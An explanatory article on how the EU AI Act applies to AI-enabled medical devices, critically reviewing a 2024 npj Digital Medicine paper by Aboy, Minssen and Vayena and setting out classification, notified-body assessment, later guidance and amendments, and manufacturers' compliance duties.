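# Mateo Aboy on what the EU AI Act means for regulated digital medical products

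## What did Aboy, Minssen and Vayena set out to explain?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in hiring, schools, policing and consumer products as well as in medicine. Companies that sell medical devices in the EU already had to comply with device law, and many whose products contain AI will have to comply with the AI Act too. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Aboy, Minssen and Vayena (2024) set out to explain how the two sets of rules fit together.

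Mateo Aboy, Timo Minssen and Effy Vayena published their article in *npj Digital Medicine* on 6 September 2024, five weeks after the EU AI Act entered into force. Aboy directs research in technology and law at the University of Cambridge, Minssen heads a centre for bioscience innovation law at the University of Copenhagen, and Vayena is professor of bioethics at ETH Zurich. They set out to explain how the Act applies to medical devices that use AI, how it classifies them, what compliance requires, and what the "provider" has to do. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For a medical device, this is normally the manufacturer.

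Aboy, Minssen and Vayena argue that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk, the most strictly regulated category of AI that the Act permits, so the manufacturer must meet many AI-specific duties on top of its existing ones. (This isn't true of every device, because high-risk status depends on whether device law requires an outside assessor.) The manufacturer can fit much of the extra work into files and procedures it already keeps. But the three doubt that small firms can manage the combined load, or that Europe has enough certifying organisations. They also worry about products built on large language models, which weren't made for a particular medical use, and they worry that a fixed legal text may not keep up with a fast-moving technology. They attribute all four concerns to the EU adding a "horizontal" law, which covers a technology across all industries, to a sector that already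 has its own rules.

Aboy and colleagues point out that many developers of medical AI already document and test their models in roughly the way the Act requires, and they think compliance could become a selling point. Minssen was blunter, saying "We were not necessarily best, but we were first" in an interview for *Europe strikes first* (Busch, 2024) two months after the article appeared.

Aboy's earlier research explains some of the article's aims. In 2023 he and two co-authors mapped the patents on medical machine learning, and the article uses that work to show that companies with European headquarters rank among the top owners of such patents. Aboy, Minssen and Vayena ask whether the AI Act could cause Europe to lose that position, and they propose comparing patenting before and after the Act takes effect. In 2024 Aboy also published a study of De Novo, the American route to market for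 new kinds of moderate-risk device, which helps explain why the article repeatedly compares European requirements with American ones.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which is Danish and controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, paid for part of the research, according to the acknowledgements in *Navigating the EU AI Act*. Its grant went to a bioscience law programme described in the acknowledgements as scientifically independent. The EU also supported Minssen's share of the work through the CLASSICA research project.

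### How a device reaches the EU market

An EU regulation applies directly as binding law in every member state, whereas a directive sets a goal, which each country writes its own law to reach. Despite its name, the AI Act is a regulation, as are the two laws on devices, Regulation 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR) and Regulation 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic devices (the IVDR). In vitro diagnostics are tests on samples taken from the body, such as blood or tissue.

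Software can be a medical device. The European Commission (2025), in the memorandum to a proposal for revising device law, lists software alongside instruments, implants and reagents. Whether any of these counts as a medical device depends on the use its manufacturer intends. A program for sharpening holiday photographs would become a medical device if its maker sold it to find tumours on scans.

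Device law then classifies the product by how much harm it could do. The MDR has four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. An ordinary wheelchair is in Class I and a pacemaker is in Class III. The IVDR's classes run from A to D, with specimen tubes in Class A and tests that screen donated blood for HIV in Class D.

No EU agency approves devices as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in the United States. Instead, the manufacturer must show that the product meets the legal requirements, through a procedure called conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it in every member state. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer does this assessment alone, which is known as self-certification. For the higher classes, it needs a notified body.

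A notified body is an independent organisation, often a private testing or certification company, that a member state has designated and "notified" to the European Commission. It audits the manufacturer's quality management system (the documented procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting products) and examines the technical documentation, which must show that the product meets the law. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which the device needs before it can go on sale. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees. The concern about capacity in the article comes from a shortage of notified bodies that had already delayed the MDR and IVDR before the AI Act arrived.

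### How the AI Act sorts AI, and why it covers devices

The AI Act has its own risk scale, which the European Commission's official web guide, *AI Act*, shows as a pyramid with four levels. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from 2 December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. Most of the Act's duties apply to the next level, high-risk systems. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams or sorts job applications, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The third level is limited-risk systems, whose main duty is transparency. For example, chatbot users should know that they are talking to a machine. Most AI falls into the bottom level, which has no new duties.

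This scale is separate from the MDR and IVDR classes but easy to confuse with them. A Class IIa device is in the lower half of the MDR scale, yet the AI inside it can be high-risk under the AI Act.

Aboy and colleagues add to the confusion in a summary box, which gives the correct four risk levels and then a second list of four: prohibited AI, high-risk AI, general-purpose models and low-risk AI. The second list is wrong because general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are not a risk level. The Act deals with them separately in Chapter V, which puts duties on the company that provides the model. If a high-risk medical product contains such a model, both sets of duties apply, in most cases to different companies.

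The European Commission justifies a general AI law by arguing that existing laws gave some protection but not enough. People often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they struggle to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Legislators also feared that each member state would pass its own AI law and split the single market.

The first of these arguments is weaker for medicine than for most other fields. The Commission illustrates it with hiring and public benefits, where no notified body inspected the software. Device manufacturers already had to manage risks, document their designs and monitor their products after sale. The AI Act still adds explicit rules on human oversight and on the data used to train and test a system, including a requirement to check it for bias. It also extends risk management from health and safety to fundamental rights such as privacy. Device law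 had covered these matters thinly or in general terms.

So the legislators kept medical devices under the Act by listing the MDR and IVDR in Section A of Annex I, which covers products directly subject to the high-risk duties. They chose a lighter arrangement for cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B, where the duties apply only through the product's own law.

Aboy and colleagues contrast the EU's approach with that of the United Kingdom, where the government published non-binding principles and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The UK's device regulator has issued guidance on AI as a medical device. Aboy and colleagues present the British approach as a response to the same concerns they raise about the EU's, but they offer no evidence on whether it has produced more devices or safer ones.

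### Companies outside the EU

Two rules in Article 2 extend the Act beyond the EU, and both are unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. The first applies the Act to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. The second covers providers and deployers (those who use an AI system professionally) in other countries when people in the EU use the system's output. If a hospital in Spain sends its scans to a reading service in India, and the service runs them through AI software that isn't sold in Europe, both the service and the software's maker could come under the Act because the hospital uses the result. A provider of high-risk AI from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the key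 documents for ten years and answers to the authorities.

Aboy and colleagues apply these rules to the American market. They count over 690 devices with AI that the FDA had authorised, and they expect the Act to cover and materially affect most of the international manufacturers of those devices.

This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. They don't count how many of the 690 are on sale in Europe, and the FDA's list covers only American authorisations, which give nobody the right to sell in the EU. A company that stays out of Europe, and whose results nobody there uses, has no duties under the Act. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gives the guess some support by observing that FDA clearance often works as a gateway to sales worldwide, though Lunde's concern is with low- and middle-income countries, not Europe. The guess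 also leaves out Article 111, under which a device already on the EU market when the high-risk duties start to apply becomes subject to them only if its design changes significantly.

The American total has since more than doubled from the article's figure of 690. Minssen put it at over 950 in the interview with Busch in November 2024. By September 2026 it had reached 1,614, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). All but 61 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the total. Mesko also reports that none of the 1,614 uses generative AI or a large language model, so the hybrid products that worry Aboy and his co-authors had yet to appear on the American list. The FDA warns that its list is not exhaustive,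 so the true number is probably higher.

### Outdated article numbers and a wrong date

Many of the paper's references to the AI Act lead to the wrong place because Aboy and colleagues took their article and annex numbers from an earlier draft, although they give the Act's final official number, 2024/1689. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. On 16 April it published a corrigendum that, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reported, corrected errors in the text's language and numbering. The official version came out on 12 July, eight weeks before the paper.

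The list below converts the main references to the numbering in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), shown in the right-hand column. The amendments of July 2026 did not change these numbers.

| Subject | Number in the article | Official number |
|---|---|---|
| Product laws, including the MDR and IVDR | Annex II | Annex I |
| Automatically generated logs | Article 20 | Article 19 |
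| Corrective actions and duty of information | Article 21 | Article 20 |
| Cooperation with authorities | Article 23 | Article 21 |
| Authorised representatives | Article 25 | Article 22 |
| Importers | Article 26 | Article 23 |
| Distributors | Article 27 | Article 24 |
| Responsibilities along the value chain | Article 28 | Article 25 |
| Deployers | Article 29 | Article 26 |
| EU declaration of conformity | Article 48 | Article 47 |
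| CE marking | Article 49 | Article 48 |
| Registration | Article 51 | Article 49 |
| Post-market monitoring | Article 61 | Article 72 |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Article 62 | Article 73 |
| Market surveillance | Article 63 | Article 74 |

The references to Article 6 and to Articles 8 to 18, which contain the classification rule and most of the core requirements, are still correct. Most of the other old numbers now belong to different provisions, so they can mislead readers badly. The official Annex II, for instance, lists crimes such as terrorism and kidnapping in connection with police use of facial recognition and similar techniques.

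The article also wrongly dates the start of the duties for general-purpose AI models to May 2025, twelve months after the Act's entry into force. The twelve-month interval is correct, but the Act entered into force in August 2024, so the duties began on 2 August 2025 under Article 113. The authors were most likely counting from May 2024, when the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval. Companies whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For AI in medical devices, the article gives 36 months from entry into force, which was correct when it appeared, but legislators have since moved the start to 2 August 2028.

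## When does AI make a medical device high-risk under the AI Act?

Aboy and colleagues classify every medical device that contains AI as high-risk. They include devices in which the AI is "just a minor sub-component", because it still forms part of a medical device. They also conclude that all these devices must be assessed by a notified body, even those in Class I, most of which manufacturers now certify themselves. If they were right, a company that added a small AI feature to a self-certified app would have to hire an outside assessor.

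Both claims go further than the Act does. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

1. The AI is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, such as the MDR or IVDR, or its provider intends it as a safety component of such a product.
2. The product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment under that law before it goes on sale.

For a medical device, the third party is a notified body. Aboy and colleagues state both conditions correctly when explaining when the high-risk duties start. A few paragraphs later, when they classify devices, they omit both and treat any device with AI as high-risk.

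### Why AI alone does not bring in a notified body

Under Article 6(1), a medical device's AI is high-risk only if, among other conditions, the device needs a notified body. Most Class I devices don't need one under the MDR, so their AI isn't high-risk under that article. Aboy and colleagues reverse the test for Class I devices by inferring the need for a notified body from the high-risk label.

The AI Act also doesn't fill the gap with a separate procedure for devices. Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a high-risk device must follow the procedure in the MDR or IVDR, which for an ordinary Class I device is self-certification.

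Official guidance came nine months after the article. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' device authorities, published a set of questions and answers called *MDCG 2025-6*, jointly with the board that coordinates national work on the AI Act. In it, MDCG (2025) applies Article 6(1) to each type of device:

| Type of device | Notified body involved? | Article 6(1) conditions met? |
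|---|---|---|
| MDR Class I, not sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | No | No |
| MDR Class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Class IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as skin fillers) | Yes, except some non-invasive Class I products | Yes, with the same exception |
| IVDR Class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR Class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
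| IVDR Class B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

The first row directly contradicts Aboy and colleagues. The second partly supports them, since some Class I devices do need a notified body, but they need it because they are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments, not because they use AI.

A "yes" in the right-hand column also depends on the AI being the device or a safety component of it, so the column can mislead a manufacturer whose Class IIb machine contains a harmless AI feature.

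The MDCG notes that the guidance doesn't represent the Commission's official position and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation. But the answer for Class I devices follows from the wording of Article 6(1), so it depends little on the guidance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since added this point to Article 43(3) of the Act, which now states explicitly that a high-risk safety component doesn't, by itself, oblige a manufacturer to choose a third-party assessment. The change mainly helps the makers of products such as toys, where the law lets manufacturers avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet its laws). The MDR has no such option, so the amendment changes little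 for medical devices, although it does rule out the inference that Aboy and colleagues drew.

Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) disagrees with the MDCG's reading of Class I. It argues that makers of Class I software can't use self-certification to escape high-risk status, because the MDR doesn't make self-certification depend on harmonised standards. This seems to be a mistake. The firm was commenting on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which treat self-assessment as equivalent to third-party assessment only where the manufacturer must apply harmonised standards. Class I self-certification has no such condition, so it isn't equivalent, and the AI stays outside Article 6(1).

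Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, agrees with the MDCG. He told Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, that simple, self-certified Class I devices fall outside the high-risk category.

### When a minor part is a safety component

Whether a minor AI part makes a device high-risk depends first on whether the AI is itself a device or only a component of one. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI is itself the product when it has its own intended purpose, its provider places it on the market independently, and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. A typical example is a program that searches scans for signs of disease, which is already a product under the MDR, so there is no need to determine whether it is a safety component.

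AI that sets the dose in an infusion pump is usually a component, and Article 6(1) can make a component high-risk only if it is a *safety* component. It qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger any of these, whatever the provider intended.

The Commission illustrates the failure test with a gas boiler. AI that makes the boiler burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or raise the heating bill.

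Both tests were in the Act in 2024, so Aboy and colleagues were already wrong to treat every minor AI part as high-risk. They had some excuse, since the legislators later accepted that the definition was unclear and might draw in too many systems. The Digital Omnibus made three changes:

- The definition in Article 3(14) now limits a "safety function" to an intended purpose of preventing or mitigating risks to health, safety or property.
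- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if a failure of the AI would endanger health and safety.

The European Union adds in the preamble to the amendments that AI doesn't have a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product. This is almost the reverse of the reason Aboy and colleagues gave. But they were right that AI isn't exempt just because it is a minor part of the product. A few lines of code that adjust a drug dose can be a safety component, even though a much larger program that arranges menus may not be.

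The exclusion is probably narrower in medicine than in most industries, because a late or wrong output from a device in an intensive care unit can hurt someone far more easily than one from a thermostat. Under the Commission's draft, possible failures include missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual loss of accuracy, and harm can be mental as well as physical. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or financial loss isn't enough.

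The May 2026 draft uses the definition from before the July amendment. But its account of a safety function is nearly the same as the one the legislators adopted, so its examples are still useful.

### Four devices put to the test

Suppose a company sells Class IIa software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. The AI is the device, and a Class IIa device must be assessed by a notified body, so the AI is high-risk. Aboy and colleagues get this case right, and it is the most common kind of product they discuss. Calling the software a convenience for radiologists wouldn't change its classification, because the exclusion in Article 6(1a) only stops AI from counting as a safety component and doesn't apply to AI that is itself a medical device.

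A Class IIb infusion pump might have an AI feature that learns which screens a nurse opens most often and puts them first. The pump must be assessed by a notified body, but the feature is only a component, and its purpose is convenience. It is not high-risk unless its failure could endanger a patient, for instance by hiding an alarm or delaying a change of dose. The manufacturer has to determine this from the pump's design and an analysis of how the feature could fail, because its own description of the feature is not enough. If the feature's failure could not endanger a patient, Aboy and colleagues are wrong to treat it as high-risk, even though the pump is in a high class.

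The result on each condition is reversed for a Class I app that uses AI to predict fertile days for couples trying to conceive. The AI is the device, but the manufacturer certifies it without a notified body, so it isn't high-risk under Article 6(1). The MDR still applies, as do the AI Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, which the MDCG says don't depend on the device's class. If the app had a measuring function, it would need a notified body and fall into the second row of the table.

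The last case is a hospital that builds its own AI tool to look for strokes on brain scans. Article 5(5) of the MDR allows a health institution to make a device for its own use without a notified body if it meets certain conditions, such as not transferring the device to another organisation. The MDCG concludes that AI in such a device isn't high-risk.

This is the least comfortable of the four results, because a company selling the same tool would need a notified body and have to meet all the high-risk duties, although a missed stroke is equally dangerous in both cases. The MDCG acknowledges the possible risks and promises further guidance on what hospitals should do.

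### The other route, through Annex III

A device that is not high-risk under Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. Article 6(2) applies regardless of the device's class or whether it needs a notified body. Annex III (European Union, 2024) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", which rank patients by how urgently they need treatment. A Class I triage app or a triage tool that a hospital builds for itself could therefore be high-risk.

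The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this entry broadly. Osborne Clarke reports that they include AI that ranks patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment. The guidelines exclude appointment software and tools that transcribe emergency calls.

Annex III also covers AI that sorts people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or behaviour. The draft's example is a system that analyses how patients walk and groups them by early or advanced disease. The Commission also counts heart and brain signals as biometric data, so this entry could cover a lot of monitoring software.

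The MDCG explains that for most high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. Biometric systems have separate rules. Aboy and colleagues were therefore wrong to assume that high-risk AI always needs a notified body.

Some triage software meets both tests, because it is also a medical device that needs a notified body. In 2025 the MDCG said that Annex I alone should prevail in such cases, but Osborne Clarke reads the Commission's 2026 draft as applying both routes at once. Under the Digital Omnibus, the provider now follows the procedure in device law, but the Omnibus leaves open whether all the other consequences of an Annex III listing fall away. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those under Article 6(1).

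### How many devices the mistake affects

Aboy and colleagues reach the right conclusion about most medical software, but their reasoning is wrong. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in at least Class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious decline in health or to surgery, and in Class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is also in at least Class IIa. All other software is in Class I.

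Most medical AI is meant to inform these decisions. The MDCG therefore says that most AI devices are in Class IIa or above under the MDR, or Class B or above under the IVDR, though it gives no figures.

The mistake matters most to small companies with simple apps, which are the firms Aboy and colleagues worry about. A founder who relied on the article might budget for a notified body that the law doesn't require, or leave AI out of the product to avoid needing one. The mistake also inflates the article's estimate of how much extra work notified bodies will face.

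Whether Aboy and colleagues are right could soon matter to more companies, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a change to Rule 11 that would move more software into Class I. A program that dropped from Class IIa to ordinary Class I would no longer need a notified body, so its AI would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1). If they were right, the move would not change the program's status under the AI Act. The same proposal would move the MDR and IVDR to Section B of Annex I, a change that St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*, call central to the reform.

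### A language model inside a diagnostic device

Aboy and colleagues also describe a difficult case. A device uses conventional machine learning to find disease on medical images. Its manufacturer then adds a large language model from another company to improve the device's "reasoning" and give the results in plain language. The model's developer built it for general use, but it is now part of a diagnostic product.

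This is awkward because both device law and the AI Act depend heavily on a product's intended purpose. Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation. The language model's developer may not have mentioned medicine in any of these.

The finished product is fairly easy to classify, however. The device manufacturer decides what the product is for, and here it is for diagnosis. A notified body must assess the product, and the image-reading AI makes it high-risk with or without the language model. The manufacturer could rarely argue successfully that the language model only assists the user. If the image reader finds a tumour but the language model reports a clear scan, the patient's treatment could be delayed. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's draft also allows several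 AI systems that work together to count as one.

The model developer's duties are less clear. Article 25 makes a company the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), writing about tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, goes further and argues that the user defines the intended purpose by choosing the specific use. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. The practical result is often the same, because a user who turns a general tool into a high-risk one can take on the provider's duties.

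Under the Commission's draft, high-risk uses would count as part of a system's intended purpose if the original developer presents the system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't exclude them if the developer's advertising promoted them.

The presumption probably wouldn't turn every general chatbot into a medical device, because Article 6(1) applies only to products that device law already covers, and the MDR has its own test of what a manufacturer intends. The presumption could matter more for Annex III uses such as triage, which can be high-risk without being covered by device law. The same chatbot could then have a high-risk purpose under the AI Act but no medical purpose under the MDR, the sort of confusion Aboy and colleagues predicted.

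The device manufacturer also needs information that only the model's developer has, such as how the model tends to fail. The amended Article 25 addresses this in two places, one of which is paragraph 2. If someone else turns a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must share documentation and known limitations and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

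Paragraph 4 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies AI for it, and since July 2026 it has expressly included suppliers of AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A supplier can't opt out of paragraph 4 by ruling out high-risk uses, but a model developer that forbids medical use in its terms might still argue that it never agreed to supply a medical device.

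The MDCG's 2025 guidance doesn't discuss general-purpose models. The European Commission said in its May 2026 draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when a company that adapts someone else's AI becomes its provider.

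## What must a manufacturer do, and who checks it?

Suppose a company wants to sell the Class IIa software described earlier, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. Once the high-risk duties start in August 2028, the company will have to comply with the AI Act as well as the MDR. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act apply to the software, and Article 17 applies to the procedures the company uses to make it.

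According to the MDCG, the MDR and the AI Act apply at the same time, and the AI Act deals with hazards of AI that the MDR doesn't explicitly address. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, describe the MDR as the more specific law and the AI Act as the more general one. Neither displaces the other here, though lawyers often use that distinction to decide which of two conflicting rules prevails. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets the manufacturer fit the extra tests, reports and documents into those it already produces for the MDR, and the MDCG strongly encourages this.

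### Designing the software

The MDR already requires the company to identify hazards, reduce them as far as possible and keep reviewing them while the product is in use. For this software, the obvious hazards are missed fractures and false alarms. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a similar process that also covers risks to fundamental rights. If the software missed more fractures in one ethnic group than in others, the company would have to consider the unequal treatment as well as the injuries, even if overall accuracy was good.

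Article 9 also requires the company to set its performance measures and thresholds before it tests the software, and to consider whether the product is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people. Children are a concern for this product because the growth plates in their wrists can look like fractures. The MDCG agrees with Aboy and colleagues that one risk management process can serve both laws.

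Article 10 adds more, because the MDR has no detailed rules on the data used to train a model. The MDR requires the clinical data used to evaluate the device to be reliable and represent the intended patients. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must document where its X-rays came from, how they were labelled and what is missing, then look for biases and correct them. It must also consider where the software will be used, since a model trained on images from one university hospital may do worse on images from older equipment in a rural clinic.

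Most of Article 10 is about whether the data are good enough for the task, as Aboy and colleagues explain in their main text. Their summary table is misleading because it presents Article 10 mainly as a matter of data protection and privacy.

Checking for bias may require information about patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The AI Act lets a manufacturer use this information only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. The manufacturer must delete the information once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. The European Union moved this exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a in 2026.

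The word "validation" is likely to cause mistakes. In the AI Act, validation data are what developers use to tune a model during training, but device engineers usually use "validation" to mean showing that the finished product meets its users' needs. Aboy and colleagues predicted that similar-looking requirements would cause confusion, though they gave no example.

### Preparing it for use in hospitals

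The MDR's traceability rules let authorities follow a device through the supply chain. Article 12 of the AI Act also requires the software to log events automatically. If a hospital investigates a missed fracture, the log could show which version of the software analyzed the X-ray. The company must keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and hospitals have a similar duty for theirs.

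Under the MDR, the instructions must explain the product's purpose, limitations and risks. Article 13 of the AI Act requires more detail about the AI, including how accurate it is, how the company measured that accuracy and what could reduce it. If the software performs badly on wrists in plaster casts, for example, the instructions should warn radiologists.

Article 14 requires manufacturers to design the AI so that people can oversee it. A radiologist, for example, must be able to understand the software's limits and disregard its output, and the manufacturer must account for people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The MDR already covers user error, and the MDCG treats human oversight as a form of risk control. The MDCG also warns that human intervention can be dangerous. For instance, the design of a highly autonomous surgical robot shouldn't let a person interrupt a critical part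 of the operation if that would leave the patient at risk.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The MDR already requires reliable software and protection against unauthorised access, so the main addition is protection against attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training images to make the model miss fractures. A new Article 42(3) lets some products meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. This company can't use it, because that law doesn't cover medical devices.

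The company must still carry out the MDR's clinical evaluation, which has no direct equivalent in the AI Act. It must show that the software is safe and that its results are clinically relevant.

### One file and one quality system

The company must record all this in its technical documentation. Annex IV of the AI Act requires a description of the system's design and architecture, the main choices and assumptions behind it, the training methods and data, the computing resources, and the tests and their results. Aboy and colleagues say Article 11(2) of the Act allows the company to keep this in the same file as its MDR documents.

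They are right, but they present the single file as an option that they expect manufacturers to take, when it is mandatory. Article 11(2) says that a single set of documentation "shall be drawn up", as the MDCG also points out. They also expect manufacturers simply to append the Annex IV material to the existing file. That would be legal, but the company might then have to maintain two accounts of the same risks, so merging them would often be better.

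Device manufacturers commonly follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management systems. ISO 42001 is a newer standard for managing AI in any kind of organisation. Aboy and colleagues also conclude that a device manufacturer doesn't need a separate ISO 42001 system, because Article 17 allows it to add the AI procedures to the quality management system it already has.

The MDCG confirms that the two can be combined, though it doesn't name either standard. But an ISO 13485 certificate isn't enough to show compliance with Article 17, which lists 13 aspects the system must cover. The fracture software company would probably need new procedures for managing training data, for example. It could use ISO 42001 as a guide without seeking certification.

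Aboy and colleagues also argue that the AI Act requires "substantially more" documentation than the FDA, especially for devices that go through the 510(k) or De Novo routes. This is plausible, but they don't compare the two sets of requirements item by item. Both studies they cite are about De Novo, and one examines the clinical evidence for therapeutic devices, which is weak evidence about documentation for diagnostic AI.

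The comparison also leaves out how much of the documentation an outsider reads. The FDA reviews every 510(k) submission, but American manufacturers keep other design records they don't submit. In Europe, a notified body examines the files for only a sample of a manufacturer's Class IIa devices. A longer European file is therefore more work for the manufacturer, but it doesn't necessarily get a closer review before sale.

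### Standards and forms that are still missing

Harmonised standards would make it easier for the company to show that it complies. A joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is working on standards for the AI Act, including one on data and bias. The work is late, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. These could be especially useful for device manufacturers, but they are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, so they will probably arrive even later than those. The Commission must separately publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the two laws' documents, risk management and quality systems.

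Small companies are also waiting for a simplified form for the Annex IV documentation. In 2024 Aboy and colleagues noted that the Commission had not yet produced it. The amended Article 11(1) still requires the Commission to create the form but sets no deadline. It also extends the form to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. Notified bodies must accept the form.

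Article 63 contains a similar concession on quality management, which the amendment extended from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises. Neither concession simplifies the MDR's requirements, so a small device company would save work only on the AI part of its file and procedures.

### What the notified body checks

Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the MDR's conformity assessment. For Class IIa software, it examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device from each category. The MDCG says this sampling rule also applies to devices with high-risk AI. The notified body will therefore examine the fracture software's documentation if that is the company's only product, but if the company sells ten similar image readers, the body may issue the certificate after examining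 the documentation for one of them.

The original Article 43(3) referred to parts of Annex VII that deal with technical documentation. The 2026 version also explicitly requires the body to assess the AI quality management system and keep it under surveillance. Annex VII allows the body to examine the training and test data where necessary, ask for more evidence and carry out its own tests. If other reasonable ways of checking the software have failed, it can ask for access to the trained model. A company whose training data don't meet the requirements must retrain the model before applying again.

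Once the product passes, the company signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws. It doesn't have to register the software in the AI Act's database, because Article 49 requires registration only for systems covered by Annex III.

### After the software is sold

The MDR already requires the company to monitor its product, and to update its safety report on a Class IIa device at least every two years. Article 72 of the AI Act also requires a plan for checking that the AI continues to meet the Act's requirements. The MDCG considers the main change to be that the company must, where relevant, monitor how its AI interacts with other AI systems. For example, a hospital might use another AI tool to sharpen X-rays before the fracture software analyzes them. An update to that tool could make the fracture software less accurate, even though the fracture software's code hadn't changed.

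The company can include this in its MDR monitoring plan. The MDCG's guidance refers to a binding template that the Commission was supposed to adopt by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus has replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

Aboy and colleagues list the reporting of serious incidents among the AI Act's duties, but they don't mention that, for medical devices, Article 73(10) requires a separate report only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Most injuries will therefore need only a report under the MDR. For example, if a missed fracture seriously harms a patient, the company reports it under the MDR, normally within 15 days and sooner if the patient dies.

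The company may also want to retrain its model on new X-rays. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but a change doesn't count as one if the company planned it and the notified body assessed it at the start. The MDCG says such a planned change shouldn't count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. For unplanned changes, the two laws have separate tests, and in 2025 the MDCG was waiting for Commission guidelines before explaining how the tests relate.

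### Can the same notified body do both jobs?

Aboy and colleagues called it the "best-case scenario" for existing MDR notified bodies to be considered competent to assess AI. Article 43(3) allows this only if the authority that approved the body under device law has checked that the body is independent of the companies it assesses, has the necessary competence and employs enough people who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data. The 2026 amendment also requires the body's existing notification to provide evidence of this check. An authority that assessed a body's knowledge of software several years ago may not have asked about training data.

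These bodies must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Act doesn't make clear whether a body that has applied can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision. The preamble describes the temporary power to assess AI as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk duties for devices begin. But Article 43(3) sets a deadline only for the application, and a preamble can't override an article, so a body that applies on time can probably continue.

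The body must list in its application the types of AI it wants to assess, using the codes in the new Annex XIV. To assess the fracture software, it would need the codes for MDR devices and for machine learning that processes images. If the company added a language model, the body would probably also need the code for generative AI.

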